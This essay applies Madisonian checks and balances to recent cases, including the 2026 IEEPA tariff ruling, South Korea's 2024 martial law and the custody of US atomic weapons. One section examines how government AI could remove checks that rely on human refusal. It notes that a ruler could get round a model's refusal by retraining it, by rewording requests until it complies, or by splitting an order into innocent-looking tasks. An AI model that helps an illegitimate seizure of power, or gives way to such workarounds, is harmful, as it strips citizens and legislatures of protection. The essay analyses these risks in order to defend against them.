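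Madison had a similar idea in October 1788, when he wrote to Jefferson that a bill of rights might serve as "a signal for rousing & uniting the superior force of the community" against officials who betrayed the public. He thought a bill of rights would do little against an oppressive majority, because the majority was the superior force. He added that if a rebellion frightened both the people and the government, no written prohibition would prevent the suspension of habeas corpus, the right to have a court review one's imprisonment.

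The same case is also a problem for Weingast's model. Suppose the ruler taxes only the merchants. The farmers keep 8 if they stay out and 7 if they help the merchants resist, so they stay out, and the merchants give way. The farmers have a reason to help only if they may be taxed next. At the discount factor of 0.8 used in the earlier examples, they should help if they think deserting the merchants would expose them to more than a one in twelve chance of the same tax in each later year. If the ruler also gives them 1 from what he takes, that chance has to exceed one in six. A ruler who can convince one group that it is safe can therefore divide his subjects while giving that group little or nothing.

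In the 1680s, England's Tories made the mistake of acquiescing while the Crown suppressed their Whig rivals. They joined the Whigs in 1688, after James II turned on the Tories too, and the two parties then agreed on a Declaration of Rights that listed what a king could not do. This history fits a general claim in *The logic of commitment* that the rule of law should last longer where the law is more equal. Farmers, for example, will fight harder for a rule that protects both them and merchants than for one that protects only merchants.

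Party loyalty makes the signal harder to interpret. Levy observes that when the opposition accuses a president of breaking the law, many people take it for ordinary party opposition, and the president's own party doesn't want to repeat the charge. A president can also claim to speak for the whole people with one voice, which a divided legislature or disagreeing judges cannot do. Gradual encroachment is a further weakness of the model. In the example, nobody would resist a single tax below 1, because resisting costs more than paying.

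### What a strong ruler gains from limits

The stronger party may also want limits on itself. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, describes a leader who needs supporters to win power and promises to reward them afterwards. Once he has won, he can save money by breaking his promise. Supporters who foresee this will not risk much for him, so he does better by gathering them in a court that could bring him down if he cheated one of them. This explains why even a warlord might accept a constitution of sorts, but it protects only the people whose help he needs, and he and his supporters can still rob everyone else.

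Lenders can also have a stake in whether a government obeys its constitution. Levinson recounts Douglass North and Weingast's argument that England's government could borrow more, and at lower interest, after 1688 because Parliament controlled the Crown's finances and independent judges protected property. Before then, lending to the king was risky because he could cancel his debts. David Stasavage later objected that the government's credit depended on which interests held the majority in Parliament. His objection matters for Madison too, since it implies that a rule moving power from one body to another helps only if the new holders support the rule's purpose.

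Rulers also need people to carry out their orders. Naqvi, Neumärker and Pech (2018), in *Consolidated Democracy, Constitutional Stability, and the Rule of Law*, argue that civil servants and police have reason to refuse unlawful orders if they expect a later, law-abiding government not to enforce its predecessor's unlawful acts. Suppose a president promises an officer a pension worth 10 for closing a newspaper, and the officer would need at least 5 to make up for the risk and disgrace. If he sees a 60 percent chance that a lawful government will take over and cancel the pension, the promise is worth only 4 to him, and he is better off refusing. If he sees only a 20 percent chance, the promise is worth 8, and he is better off obeying. Here too, people help uphold the law when they expect it to hold. The soldiers whom South Korea's president sent to parliament in December 2024 faced a similar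 calculation.

### Why offices outlast rights

These models explain how a limit can last once people believe in it. Levinson asks why institutions, such as elections and courts, inspire that belief more than rights on paper do. Part of his answer is that a fight over who governs is so damaging that losers often prefer a settlement they dislike. A party that expects to lose office someday also has a reason to leave the courts and the electoral rules alone while it governs.

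Institutions gain defenders as they age. American parties have organised themselves around the presidency and the states, and advocacy groups have spent decades learning how to win in court. Much of that work would be wasted under a new system. Institutions also give power to people who will use it to preserve those institutions. Newly enfranchised voters, for example, don't vote to give up the franchise. Habit also helps institutions last, and Levinson points to Madison's remark in Federalist No. 49 about the veneration that time gives a government.

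Levinson admits that ordinary policies can entrench themselves in the same ways. Homeowners defend the tax deduction for mortgage interest at least as fiercely as most people defend the Senate. He thinks institutions still have an advantage because each produces many future decisions, most of which nobody can foresee. A party has less reason to try to abolish the Senate than to repeal a particular tax, because it knows exactly what it loses from the tax but not whether abolishing the Senate would help or hurt it over the next thirty years.

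American history gives this theory mixed support. After losing the election of 1800, the Federalists tried to keep power in the courts, but Jefferson's party repealed their Judiciary Act of 1801, began impeaching Federalist judges and intimidated the Supreme Court into submission. The federal courts were then about twelve years old, and few people had built careers or expectations around them. This fits Levinson's account, but it also means that a new institution may have little of the protection he describes when it is most vulnerable.

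Levinson's mechanisms also protect the offices better than the boundaries between them. Every party needs a presidency to win and a Congress to sit in, but few politicians' careers depend on whether Congress or the president decides where to send troops. The offices of 1789 still exist, but much of the power has moved between them. Levinson himself concludes that ambition has not guarded the separation of powers as Madison expected.

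The legal scholar Josh Chafetz replies that Levinson relies too much on interest. He argues that people also feel a moral obligation to accept the community's decisions, drawing on an account of political morality that goes back to Aristotle and influenced the framers. That sense of obligation helps explain why officials obey even when they would gain by disobeying. It also makes Weingast's signal more believable, because each group can expect some of the others to resist on principle. But people may stop feeling bound by shared rules when they see others gain from breaking them, so duty probably needs some enforcement behind it.

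### Does rivalry serve the public?

Even branches that survive and fight each other might not benefit the public. Madison's argument that ambition can counteract ambition resembles Adam Smith's invisible hand, by which merchants who seek only profit end up serving their customers. In *The Invisible Hand in Legal and Political Theory*, Adrian Vermeule (2010) asks when legal scholars can justify an institution this way. They need to identify a mechanism that turns selfish acts into a public benefit, as prices do in a market. A baker who charges too much loses customers to the baker next door, but a senator who holds up a good appointment to win a favour may lose nothing.

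Vermeule also warns that meeting only some of the conditions for an invisible hand can be worse than meeting none. The licence example supports this, since two offices that could each sell their consent left merchants worse off than a single monopolist did. Public spirit can also either support such a system or interfere with it. Rivalry between the branches depends on some people who are not seeking advantage, such as judges who follow the law against their own party. But a senator who puts national unity before the Senate's powers may let a president take those powers.

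Madison can partly answer this. He did not rely on self-interest alone, and in No. 57 he hoped for rulers with the "most virtue to pursue" the common good. He also claimed less for rivalry than Smith claimed for competition. Competition among bakers has to produce good bread at a fair price, while rivalry among the branches only has to keep any one of them from gaining tyrannical power. Selfish obstruction may be enough for that, even if it produces poor laws.

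### The case that presidents are already unbound

Eric Posner and Vermeule go much further in *The Executive Unbound* (2010), arguing that the Madisonian system is already gone and that neither Congress nor the courts can seriously restrain a modern president. Legislators and judges move more slowly than crises do, know less than the executive, and fear being blamed for getting in its way. After the 2001 attacks and again in the 2008 financial crisis, Congress gave the executive sweeping authority within weeks. In their view, the laws Congress passed in the 1970s to control presidents' use of war and emergency powers have mostly failed.

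They do not expect a dictatorship to follow. A president needs popularity to win re-election and get anything done, and people who distrust him will not give him the discretion he wants, so he may constrain himself to win their trust, for example by appointing members of the other party. On this account, politics and public opinion provide the restraint that lawyers credit to the Constitution.

Richard Pildes replied in *Law and the President* (2012) that law and politics are harder to separate than this. Voters, allies and officials judge a president partly by whether he keeps the law, so he loses support if he is found to have broken it. Weingast's model is similar. If public opinion restrains presidents, citizens need a common standard for deciding when to object, and the law is an obvious one.

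The more serious objection, from Levy's lecture, is that political pressure may match the law only by coincidence, because it reflects what the public objects to. A president can do what he likes to a small, unpopular group if most voters are indifferent or pleased. Posner and Vermeule may well be right that public opinion prevents a general tyranny, but members of that group would still depend on the majority's goodwill, and so would lack freedom as non-domination.

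Practice inside the executive gives some support to both sides. *The Practice of Executive Constitutionalism* describes how the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issues opinions that bind the rest of the executive, much as a court would. But this check is weak if the president can bypass it, as Trump's second administration appears to have done by issuing executive orders without the department's normal legal review.

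The same article notes that the executive often complies with provisions like the one the Supreme Court struck down in *INS v. Chadha*. Some Defense Department rules still require officials to get approval from congressional committees for certain spending changes. The courts would not enforce that requirement, but the department needs money from the same committees every year, and an agency that ignored them could expect a smaller budget. Repeated dealings can evidently lead an agency to observe a limit that the courts have declared void, although this limit protects the committees' influence more directly than it protects anyone's liberty.

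### The emergency tariffs

Posner and Vermeule might have chosen the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, or IEEPA, to illustrate their claims, but a dispute over it put those claims to a hard test. The act lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. In 2025 Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and used the act to tax imports from almost every country. The rates changed rapidly, and the total on most Chinese goods reached 145 percent. His lawyers argued that no court could review the declarations.

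Congress held the tariff power and did little to defend it. Its Republican majorities did not enact the tariffs, and the House's calendar rule delayed votes on ending the emergencies. With a few Republican votes, the Senate passed several resolutions to end the emergencies, and the House narrowly approved one on the Canadian tariffs in February 2026, but none became law.

The plaintiffs, two small businesses in one case and five others with twelve states in another, had their own money at stake. *Self-Enforcing Federalism* (de Figueiredo and Weingast, 1997) asks what stops a national government from overwhelming its constituent units, and argues that a federation lasts only if officials at every level gain by keeping its rules. In Federalist No. 46, Madison imagined states resisting through popular refusal to cooperate with federal officers, obstruction by state officials and, as a last resort,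 their militias. Here the states sued, and they shared the cost with private firms that cared far more about their import bills than about the powers of Congress.

In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held on 20 February that IEEPA authorises no tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that a tariff is a tax, that the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and that the government could name no other statute in which a power to "regulate" included a power to tax. The act also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids anyone to tax. Three of the six also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to speak clearly before reading a law as granting an extraordinary power. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic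 Powers* (2026) explains that the decision affirmed a lower court's judgment against two sets of tariffs.

Party loyalty predicts these votes less well than it predicts votes in Congress. Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, all Republican appointees, joined the three Democratic appointees. Trump had appointed Gorsuch and Barrett, but they no longer needed anything from him. Madison expected permanent tenure to give judges this independence. However, Trump's third appointee, Brett Kavanaugh, dissented.

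The law firm Paul, Weiss, in *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs*, notes that the ruling removed the legal basis for many of the previous year's tariffs and that Trump responded with an executive order ending collection of the IEEPA duties. The same day, he announced a 10 percent surcharge on most imports under the Trade Act of 1974. Kavanaugh had written that the president could probably impose "most if not all" of the tariffs under other statutes.

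The president had claimed that IEEPA let him set any tariff rate on any country for any length of time. After the Court stopped him, he turned to the Trade Act, which capped his surcharge at 15 percent and limited it to 150 days unless Congress voted to extend it. Other tariff laws require an investigation first, so using them would mean giving reasons. A sceptic can fairly say that he replaced one statute with another, and he had already collected the tariffs for about a year, but the Court's reading of IEEPA meant he could no longer avoid these limits.

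His compliance is weaker evidence that the law binds presidents. He gave up fairly little by obeying, since other statutes were available, and the tariffs had many opponents in business and among voters, so Posner and Vermeule could attribute his compliance to politics. But defiance would also have required customs officers to demand money that every importer knew the courts would order the government to return, a difficulty their theory tends to understate. The ruling gave importers and officials the common signal that Weingast's model requires, without help from Congress.

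### A third option, or a kind of constraint

Rivalry between the branches does not seem to sustain itself once the Constitution has started it. Legislators often follow their party instead of defending their office, and offices that do pursue their own interests can gain by combining against the public. Madison's design therefore does not seem to be a third remedy, separate from both countervailing power and constitutional constraint.

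Most of the power that American branches have against each other comes from law. A medieval lord who quarrelled with the king still had his land and his armed men, but a senator who votes against a nominee has nothing comparable once people stop believing that the president needs the Senate's consent. The veto works only because clerks, judges and soldiers refuse to treat a vetoed bill as law. Madison's design is therefore better understood as constitutional constraint, in which standing rules give people the power to resist one another.

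A constitution needs a balance of power to work, though a looser one than Madison suggests when he writes of arming each department against attack. The Supreme Court is far weaker than the president. It has to be independent enough to declare a breach of the constitution, and other people have to be able to act on its ruling. In Peru, the constitution failed to restrain Fujimori because the army and much of the public supported him, and he did not need anyone else's support.

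The constitution and its rival branches depend on each other in a circle like the one that supports a currency. People accept banknotes because they expect others to accept them, and nobody has to force each sale. Such an arrangement can last for centuries, but it can also fail within days if enough people expect it to. A constitution is safer from sudden collapse when a president needs many people's cooperation to govern and those people can refuse without serious harm to themselves.

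## How AI changes the checks that depended on human cooperation

Federalist 51 is about the people at the top of government and hardly mentions those who carry out their orders. Yet a president who wants to shut a newspaper needs police to enter the building, clerks to prepare the paperwork and guards to hold the editor. Any of them can refuse, work slowly or call a reporter. Madison described a similar check in No. 46, but he imagined citizens and state officials refusing, not the federal government's own employees.

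A refusal achieves more when the ruler can't bypass the person who refuses. Suppose an unlawful order needs ten people's help, and each refuses with probability 0.05, independently of the others. The order is carried out with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. If it needs fifty people, the probability falls to about 0.08. These people hold joint authority in practice, although no law gives it to them. If the ruler can replace anyone who refuses, their authority is parallel and each refusal only delays him, though a fairly short delay made a great difference in South Korea in December 2024.

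### Martial law in Seoul

President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television at 22:27 on 3 December. The opposition controlled the National Assembly, was cutting his budget and had impeached several of his officials. His decree banned the Assembly's activities, but the constitution obliges a president to lift martial law if a majority of all members demands it. The Assembly has 300 seats, so Yoon had to keep the votes against him below 151.

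The Constitutional Court found that Yoon had troops sent to the Assembly and telephoned the police chief six times (Asia Business Daily, *Full Text of Constitutional Court Ruling*). The police blocked the entrances, so some members climbed over fences and others never got in. Because the Assembly did not yet have enough members present to vote, Yoon told the special forces command to "break down the door and pull out those inside".

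*The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) names several officers who obstructed the operation. Colonel Kim Moon-sang, who controlled the airspace over the capital, refused to let the special forces' helicopters through at 22:46, and three times in all, because nobody would tell him clearly what the flight was for. The helicopters arrived at 23:40, about 40 minutes late. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, who had been ordered to bring the lawmakers out, told his troops to stop short of a bridge and wait.

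Others obeyed part of their orders. The head of the special forces, Kwak Jong-keun, sent his troops to the Assembly but said he had defied an order to drag members out, which he judged "clearly illegal", according to Bloomberg's *Special Forces Chief in Seoul Defied Order to Drag Out Lawmakers* (2024). The Diplomat's *The Martial Law Crisis* (2025) describes a brigade commander who kept the live ammunition himself and ordered his men to avoid contact with civilians. Soldiers on their way to seize the election commission's servers stopped at a convenience store to eat instant noodles, The Korea Times (2024) reported. But the Court found that troops at the commission controlled access to the building, took the duty officers' phones and photographed the computer system, though they removed no servers.

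At 01:02 the Assembly voted 190 to 0 to end martial law. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, soldiers backed down when legislators told them of the vote. Yoon lifted the decree at 04:30.

The National Assembly's vote to lift martial law helped stop the president, although *Making Sense of South Korea's Senseless Martial Law Declaration* argues that the military's self-restraint was seemingly the only thing that did. Most of the officers were stalling. Without the vote, they would still have been under the president's command, with martial law in force, and he would have had time to find more willing commanders. The vote gave them a lawful reason to leave and, as in Weingast's model, gave everyone the same clear signal that the president was now breaking the constitution.

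The vote in turn depended on the delay. Without Colonel Kim's refusals, the helicopters would have landed at about 23:00, half an hour after the declaration. If soldiers had then kept out 40 of the 190 members who later voted, the motion would have failed by one vote. The German research institute GIGA concludes that the slow mobilisation gave lawmakers time. The Court credited the quick vote to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who performed their duties passively. The Assembly needed its legal power, but it also needed people who were slow to stop it from using that power, and Peru's Congress had lacked such people in 1992.

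Some refusals mattered more than others. Every helicopter needed Colonel Kim's clearance, so he could hold up the whole force. Lieutenant Colonel Ryu Ga-young, the legal director of the army's 1st Corps, advised that an order to set up a joint command room with the police was illegal, and her corps sent no troops. Her refusal hindered Yoon much less because other corps did send troops.

Some of the officers spoke of conscience and some of law. Semafor's *South Korea's military resisted martial law attempt* (2024) suggests that others moved slowly because participants in earlier coups had been prosecuted. The courts have since given future officers more reason to fear prosecution. *Former President Yoon Suk Yeol Sentenced to Life Imprisonment for Leading Insurrection* (2026) lists sentences of 30 years for the former defence minister and 12 for the national police chief. According to Won,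 the police chief had refused to help arrest lawmakers but had sent the police to the Assembly.

Human cooperation can also protect a ruler. *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (Kim, 2026) reports that one of Yoon's other convictions covers his use of presidential guards to resist arrest weeks after his impeachment. He needed the guards' cooperation, just as he had needed that of the helicopter crews.

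### What AI could take away

If the airspace controller had been a program that approved any request with the right military code, it would have cleared the helicopters at 22:46. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, cites the Korean refusals in *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* and warns that unconstrained or personally loyal AI systems could remove this check.

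*Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) compares the reasons federal employees and AI systems have to refuse to break the law. The law protects employees who refuse, a later president may prosecute those who don't, and employees have moral and political commitments of their own. An AI system has none of these reasons unless somebody builds them in, and its developers will normally optimise it to do what its users want.

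Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked in the Justice Department, had developed the argument in a lecture, *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025). He holds that the real limits on presidents have always been practical. A president can't supervise nearly three million employees, whatever the Constitution says about his authority over them. Harry Truman predicted that his successor, General Eisenhower, would say "Do this! Do that!" and nothing would happen. Rozenshtein thinks AI could remove these limits in five ways: more emergency powers, complete enforcement of the law, control of information, secrecy combined with opaque software, and central control of the bureaucracy. These changes would affect an officer's motive to resist, his means of resisting and the time he has to do it.

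Emergency powers weaken the motive to refuse orders. Kwak refused an order because he thought it plainly illegal, and fewer orders look plainly illegal under a declared emergency. Rozenshtein imagines a foreign attack on the electricity grid, carried out with AI, after which the president orders surveillance of network traffic and automatic screening of payments. The attack ends within 48 hours, but the surveillance continues, and the next emergency adds more. The president's own AI systems might also assess the threat. A leader may even create an emergency to gain these powers. On 4 December 2026 a South Korean appeal court sentenced Yoon to 23 years over drones sent into North Korea to create a pretext for martial law, as Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026) reported.

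Rozenshtein's argument also relies on courts deferring to presidents in emergencies, and he gave Trump's tariffs as an example of how presidents use emergency powers. The Supreme Court ruled against the tariffs four months later, which suggests that judges are less deferential than he feared, at least about taxes.

Control of information also affects the motive to resist. The First Amendment does not limit what the government itself says, and AI makes it easy to tell every citizen something different. In Rozenshtein's example, Congress is investigating a presidential scandal. A parent in Ohio who worries about crime sees messages claiming that the investigation threatens police funding. Her neighbour, a law student, sees messages claiming that it violates due process. People who have not seen the same violation have no common signal to resist. The example is extreme because it assumes that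 the government can also persuade social media companies to bury news of the hearings.

Complete enforcement takes away some of the means of resistance. Police and prosecutors have never been able to pursue every offence, so they choose which to pursue and can show mercy. Rozenshtein describes a system that finds every person who has overstayed a visa and automatically issues instructions to immigration officers. Officials would then have no discretion to spare anyone. Punishment also becomes harsher without any new law, because Congress set the penalties expecting officials to ignore most minor cases. A president could reply that he was only carrying out what Congress had enacted, which makes this the hardest of the five to call an encroachment.

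In a more centralized system, the White House would train a model on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts. Rozenshtein calls it "TrumpGPT". Agencies would have to check every memo and recommendation against it. It would supply a presidential opinion even on subjects the president had never thought about, such as wetlands permits or organic labels. Staff could occasionally show him a sample of its decisions and correct it. Officials whom the software replaced would lose their means of resisting. Those who kept their jobs would have less motive to resist, because the same software could read their messages and detect stalling.

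Madison contributed to this problem in the First Congress in 1789, when he proposed that the president alone should be able to remove the heads of departments. That gave presidents some control over those few officials, but everyone below them remained hard to direct.

Secrecy combined with opaque software mainly removes the time people have to question an action. The law professor Ashley Deeks calls the combination a "double black box" because even the AI system's designers cannot fully explain it, and classification hides it from Congress and the courts. In Rozenshtein's illustration, a foreign system probes the American grid at 3:47 in the morning. An American system chooses a counterattack in under a second and has disrupted the enemy's air defences within three minutes. The officer on duty hears about it at 3:51, too late to question it first, whereas Colonel Kim had time to ask what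 the flight was for.

In this scenario the president learns of the attack only at breakfast and has gained little control over it, so the example is better evidence that people lose power to standing instructions. The president, a general or a contractor might have written those instructions.

### How much control a president would gain

Interviewing Rozenshtein in December 2025 for *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Jack Goldsmith said he suspected that the federal government lacks the competence to build anything like this within three to five years. He also asked how a model could learn the wishes of a president who changes his mind. American forces had struck a boat near Venezuela twice that September, and Trump later said he would not have wanted the second strike. A model trained on his speeches might not have predicted that.

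Rozenshtein conceded that Trump's preferences are unstable, but said the software only has to follow the president more closely than the officials who now do the work, not perfectly. He expects it to do best on routine decisions that no political appointee is watching. A model that scores asylum applications, for instance, would be easy to build and could be set to refuse nearly everyone or nearly no one. This claim is more modest than the lecture's "complete, centralized control" but easier to believe. If the executive already has the advantage over Congress, a 10 percent increase in the president's power is serious.

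Goldsmith then asked why this would be bad. Voters elect the president but not the bureaucracy, so a civil servant who quietly blocks a lawful policy is defeating the voters' choice. He has a point, and Rozenshtein, who praises bureaucratic friction in his lecture as a protection against tyranny, doesn't fully answer it there. Friction slows good policies as well as bad ones. The Korean case suggests a narrower defence. Yoon had also won an election, but the officers who delayed him were protecting another elected body's power to overrule him. Refusing unlawful orders is easier to defend than delaying lawful ones, although in a human bureaucracy the same habits of independence support both.

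Jason DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, gives a different reply in *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model* (2026). He thinks the greater change will come from information moving up to the president. He expects presidents to have a private model with separate agents for fields such as defence, diplomacy and law, each drawing on classified data. If John F. Kennedy had had one during the Cuban missile crisis, he could have consulted it after hearing his advisers. DiNapoli assumes the model would supplement human advice, and he warns that a model that tends to flatter could create an echo chamber around the president.

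Such a model would weaken the check that subordinates place on a president, which Rozenshtein's account partly misses. Subordinates have influence because they know things the president doesn't, and an adviser can object, resign or testify. DiNapoli asks whether an AI agent that replaced a cabinet member would count as an officer of the United States. If it didn't, the Senate would have no nominee to reject. He also points out that most current limits on AI in government come from executive orders and agency directives, which a president need not follow. He suggests that Congress fund the model only if it keeps the prompts, outputs and logs that the law on presidential records requires.

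### Who gets to read the logs

O'Keefe and colleagues worry that AI will expose fewer abuses than people do. The public learned of the My Lai massacre in Vietnam and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib because insiders spoke up. The executive will build its AI systems to keep secrets, and officials with something to hide may prefer to give the work to software. Software could also act online without revealing that it belongs to the government, so a politician whose email it hacked might never know whom to sue.

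Forethought makes the opposite point, that AI systems are in principle much easier to audit than people. They write out their reasoning and create records automatically, and other AI systems can search those records for signs of abuse. Investigators have no such record of what a colonel was thinking at 22:46. This advantage holds only if the written reasoning matches what actually drives the system's behaviour and somebody outside the executive can read it. Yoon falsified the official proclamation of martial law to hide that his cabinet had not properly deliberated, and later destroyed it, but cabinet members testified about what had happened. A president with sole custody of an AI system's log could also falsify or destroy it, and there would be no witnesses to supply the missing information.

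Several proposals would therefore give the records to other institutions. Forethought wants a law requiring agencies to keep comprehensive logs of their AI use and treat them as federal records. It also wants automatic alerts to a special court or a congressional committee when a system behaves suspiciously. It would expand the national security work of the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, and let whistleblowers in secret programmes speak to Congress. O'Keefe and colleagues, who offer a research agenda more than a programme, ask whether developers could design government AI to answer congressional subpoenas and comply with court orders automatically. Such a system would give Congress and the courts, for the first time, an agent inside the executive that the president could not intimidate, though he could still try to have it reprogrammed.

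Speed is harder to deal with. A judge can stop an unlawful policy by injunction only before it has been fully carried out. If software cancels 100,000 pensions overnight, a court can order repayment, but some people will already have missed their rent. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving judges and legislators better AI tools of their own, for example to draft narrow legislation quickly once an abuse comes to light. Such tools would help the judiciary more than Congress, because faster drafting would not weaken party loyalty.

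Any president can veto limits on his own use of AI, as Rozenshtein notes. Forethought therefore proposes attaching them to the annual defence and intelligence bills, which are hard for anyone to block. It would also limit how much autonomous force one person may command and require several people to authorise its use. This would deliberately restore some of the joint authority that soldiers used to hold because they were needed. The new check would be weaker, though, because three officials who all owe their jobs to the president are more likely to agree with him, and with one another, than fifty strangers in different units. At present only a Defense Department directive governs American autonomous weapons, and the department can withdraw it.

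### Software that refuses

Developers could also build the refusal into the AI, so that it declines unlawful instructions no matter who gives them. Legal scholars call such systems law-following AI. They could improve on a human bureaucracy in one respect, because officials may sabotage lawful policies they dislike or carry out unlawful ones they like, and a law-following system would ideally do neither.

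The difficulty is deciding what the law is. In 2025, an AI customs system would have had to judge whether the emergency tariffs were lawful, a question that later divided the Supreme Court. Refusing whenever it had doubts would have put the system in the role of a court, while accepting the executive's legal opinions would have left the decision to the president's lawyers. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that the Justice Department could approve harmful uses of AI through biased legal opinions. Rozenshtein adds that nobody yet knows how to teach a model what following the law means.

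A narrower rule may work better. Forethought suggests requiring at least that government systems not help undermine the constitutional order, though it admits that this too is hard to assess. Stopping a legislature from voting is a much clearer case than a disputed tariff, but a ruler could still disguise an order to do this by splitting it into innocent-looking tasks or inventing a bomb threat at the parliament. Colonel Kim needed only a rule against clearing armed flights whose purpose nobody would explain, not knowledge of the plot, and programmers could give software the same rule.

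The AI company Anthropic takes a similar approach in the constitution it published for its model Claude in January 2026. It asks Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic itself, seize power illegitimately. Anthropic reasons that such seizures have historically needed many people's help, and it asks Claude to refuse as those people could.

The analogy is weak in one respect, because copies of one model may not decide independently, as people can. In the earlier example, fifty officials who each had a 5 percent chance of refusing stopped the order about 92 percent of the time. If fifty copies of a model all respond alike and have the same 5 percent chance, they stop it 5 percent of the time. Good training could reverse this result, since a model that refused 95 percent of such orders would stop slightly more of them than the officials, and it would not be tired or frightened.

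But a ruler can overcome the model's refusal in a single step. Yoon would have had to persuade or replace many officers, any of whom might have warned the Assembly. A ruler who wants a different model needs only to win over or coerce the company that trains it, or obtain the weights and have someone else retrain them. With a private copy, he can also try one wording after another until the model complies, whereas a conspirator who approached fifty colonels would probably be reported and arrested.

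He may not need that company. Rozenshtein's example is the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting office of Trump's second term, which used a Meta model to sort employees' replies to a mass email. Meta could not have refused, because anyone can download that model. When the government can choose among several suppliers, their authority is parallel, so one company's refusal won't stop the government unless the others refuse too. A supplier may not know how the government is using its model, since government contracts often forbid it to keep any data. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic has at least made Congress aware of the issue.

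A company can rewrite its model's principles whenever it likes, so they are not a constitutional constraint, however sincerely the company holds them. They could come closer to being one if changing them required someone else's consent, or if outsiders could at least detect the change.

For now, companies need employees to retrain their models. Forethought proposes that AI researchers form a coalition and individually pledge not to work on certain uses, following the example of the scientists who organised after the Manhattan Project. It expects employers to listen because these researchers are expensive and hard to replace. A government that wanted a more obedient model would then need the cooperation of perhaps a few hundred engineers, who could refuse, work slowly or call a reporter.

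## Atomic weapons: an earlier attempt to divide control of one technology

The United States has tried once before to divide authority over a dangerous technology. From 1947 a civilian commission held the country's atomic bombs, the armed forces trained to drop them, the president decided whether to use them, and a special committee of Congress oversaw the programme. By 1967 the armed forces held every finished weapon, and by 1977 Congress had abolished both the commission and the committee.

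### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

The army built the first bombs during the war through the Manhattan Project. An early bill for the postwar programme would have let serving officers sit on its governing board and run it day to day. Congress rejected that bill and passed Senator Brien McMahon's Atomic Energy Act, which created an Atomic Energy Commission of five full-time civilians. The commission owned the fissionable material and was to develop, make and keep the bombs. A Military Liaison Committee represented the armed forces but had no vote.

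The Act also set up the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine senators and nine representatives. It could hire its own scientists and, unlike most joint committees, handle legislation. The commission had to keep the committee informed.

However, the Act let the president direct the commission "from time to time" to deliver weapons to the armed forces. The commission could therefore keep bombs from the generals only while the president wanted it to. Using a bomb never required the commission's consent, so the two did not hold joint authority. Peter Feaver's *Guarding the Guardians* (1992) calls the arrangement assertive control, meaning that civilians restrain the military directly instead of trusting it to follow general instructions.

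### Truman refuses the generals

The dispute was about custody, which meant counting, guarding, inspecting and repairing the bombs, and making them available for training. The Pentagon's official account, *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense [Atomic Energy], 1978), describes Truman's shock in April 1947 on learning that the country had about 13 bombs, none of them assembled.

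Defense Secretary James Forrestal and the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, argued the question before Truman in July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin. According to Wainstein's *Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning*, Forrestal said that divided responsibility risked confusion if an enemy attacked, and that the men who would use the bomb had to know its defects and trust it. Lilienthal replied that the bomb was not just another weapon, because using it had enormous political consequences. Truman sided with Lilienthal. He had already told Forrestal that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant-colonel" deciding when to drop an atomic bomb. His budget director, James Webb, dreaded giving bombs to "competing, jealous, insubordinate Services".

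Forrestal's argument about speed was fairly weak in 1948. General George Kenney, who commanded the bombers, estimated that a single plane carrying a bomb might need up to five days to take off, and that an attack by a full bomber group might take thirty. Only two teams could assemble bombs, and each needed at least a day per bomb. Kenney did want the air force to control the stockpile, but changing custody alone would have removed little of this delay.

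### From nine bombs to all of them

The commission soon depended on the armed forces to look after its own weapons. By 1950, one storage site had 11 commission employees and about 500 military personnel. The commission lacked the staff to run the sites alone and had no plan to hire them.

Early bombs had a removable nuclear core, so Truman could send the rest of the bomb abroad and keep the core at home. In June 1950 he gave the military 90 bombs without cores for training, and by the end of July another 89 were in Britain. On 6 April 1951, during the Korean War, he handed over nine complete bombs, which went to Guam. Gordon Dean, Lilienthal's successor, heard about the request and called the White House, but Truman had already decided.

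In September 1952 Truman agreed that the military should hold all the weapons kept abroad and as many at home as readiness required. The next May, the acting secretaries of state and defense recommended transferring every completed weapon, according to the National Security Council's *Memorandum for the President* (1953). President Eisenhower approved only enough cores to match the bombs already overseas, but much larger transfers followed. Wainstein gives these figures:

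| Year | Held by the commission | Held by the military | Military share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 13 | 0 | 0% |
| 1951 | 429 | 9 | 2% |
| 1953 | 1,152 | 9 | 1% |
| 1954 | 1,463 | 167 | 10% |
| 1955 | 1,499 | 781 | 34% |
| 1957 | 3,578 | 2,250 | 39% |
| 1958 | 3,385 | 4,017 | 54% |
| 1959 | 3,968 | 8,337 | 68% |

The Pentagon history puts the military share in 1959 higher, at about 82 percent after that year's transfers. On either figure, the commission held more bombs than in 1953 but had far less power to stop anyone from using atomic weapons, because the military could fight a war with the thousands it already had.

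Eisenhower made an exception in 1955 for bombs above 600 kilotons, about forty times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. These stayed in the commission's custody even at bomber bases and on ships, so the commission had to send civilian custodians there. The military complained that the custodians slowed preparations, and that a civilian on board might reveal what a ship was carrying. The commission then agreed to let officers act as its custodians. The commander of a bomber base could now guard its largest bombs on the commission's behalf, so little of the original check remained.

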